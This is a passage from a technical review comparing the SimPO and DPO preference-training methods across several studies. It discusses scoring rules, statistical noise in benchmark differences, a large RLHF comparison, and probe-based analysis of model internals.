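Under flexible scoring, SimPO falls from first place to fourth, 4 points behind DPO. Li interprets SimPO's higher score under the strict rule than under the flexible one as a sign of excellent formatting, but good formatting alone should make its two scores equal. A common flexible rule takes the last number in the response as the answer. If Li's test used this rule, SimPO's model must sometimes have given the right answer and then kept writing, which would be a form of verbosity.

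The seed fault also affected the 7B runs, so each score effectively comes from a single training run. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence. SimPO's target gap was still 5 nats per token, so neither its win here nor its earlier loss is much evidence of how well SimPO performs when properly tuned.

Other tests at 1.5B showed almost no difference between methods. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SimPO scored 26.7 percent and DPO 26.5. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, SimPO averaged 59.0 percent and DPO 59.2. SimPO's poor GSM8K score therefore did not reflect a general loss of ability.

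### A larger benchmark without SimPO

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons by number of runs, but it does not test SimPO. It compares 17 methods on TL;DR and HH, using more than 3,500 training runs of a 2B Gemma model and trying three values for each of three settings per method. DPO and IPO were among the best, along with several reinforcement-learning methods.

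Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during DPO training, so their procedure differs from DPO on a fixed dataset. One of their reward functions combined overlap with a reference summary and a length penalty. They did not test dividing log-likelihoods by length, so their results support DPO as a strong baseline but do not show whether normalization would improve it.

The estimated win rates came from 200 prompts and a judge model that was right about 70 percent of the time. If the judge's errors were random, a method that truly won 70 percent of comparisons would appear to win only 58 percent. Small differences between the best methods would be hard to detect.

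### Changes inside the model

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with six methods, including DPO and SimPO, to look for differences that benchmark scores might miss. SimPO used β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0, which gives a typical target gap of 0.5 nats per token.

To examine the models' internal activations, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations which answer in a pair was preferred. The table gives each model's probe accuracy at the best layer and its MT-Bench score.

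| Model | Probe: before | Probe: DPO | Probe: SimPO | MT-Bench: before | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 84.6% | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 89.1% | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 |

DPO lowered probe accuracy by about 4 points on two of the three models, while SimPO left it almost unchanged on all three. Sinha and colleagues conclude that SimPO largely preserves the model's internal representation of preferences. Their explanation, that SimPO improves the model iteratively as PPO does, cannot account for the difference, because SimPO and DPO both train on fixed pairs.

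A simpler possibility is that the SimPO run changed the model less. Its probe results, including the size of the classifier's coefficients, were nearly identical to the starting model's. Measuring how far each model had moved from its starting point would help test this. The two runs also truncated text at different lengths, 512 tokens for DPO and 1,024 for SimPO, so they did not always train on the same answers. This affects a comparison involving length normalization because truncating a long answer changes both the sum and the average of its token log-probabilities.

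DPO and SimPO differ by at most 0.17 points on MT-Bench, and neither loss is consistently better. Each score comes from only 80 turns of conversation, so such small differences mean little.
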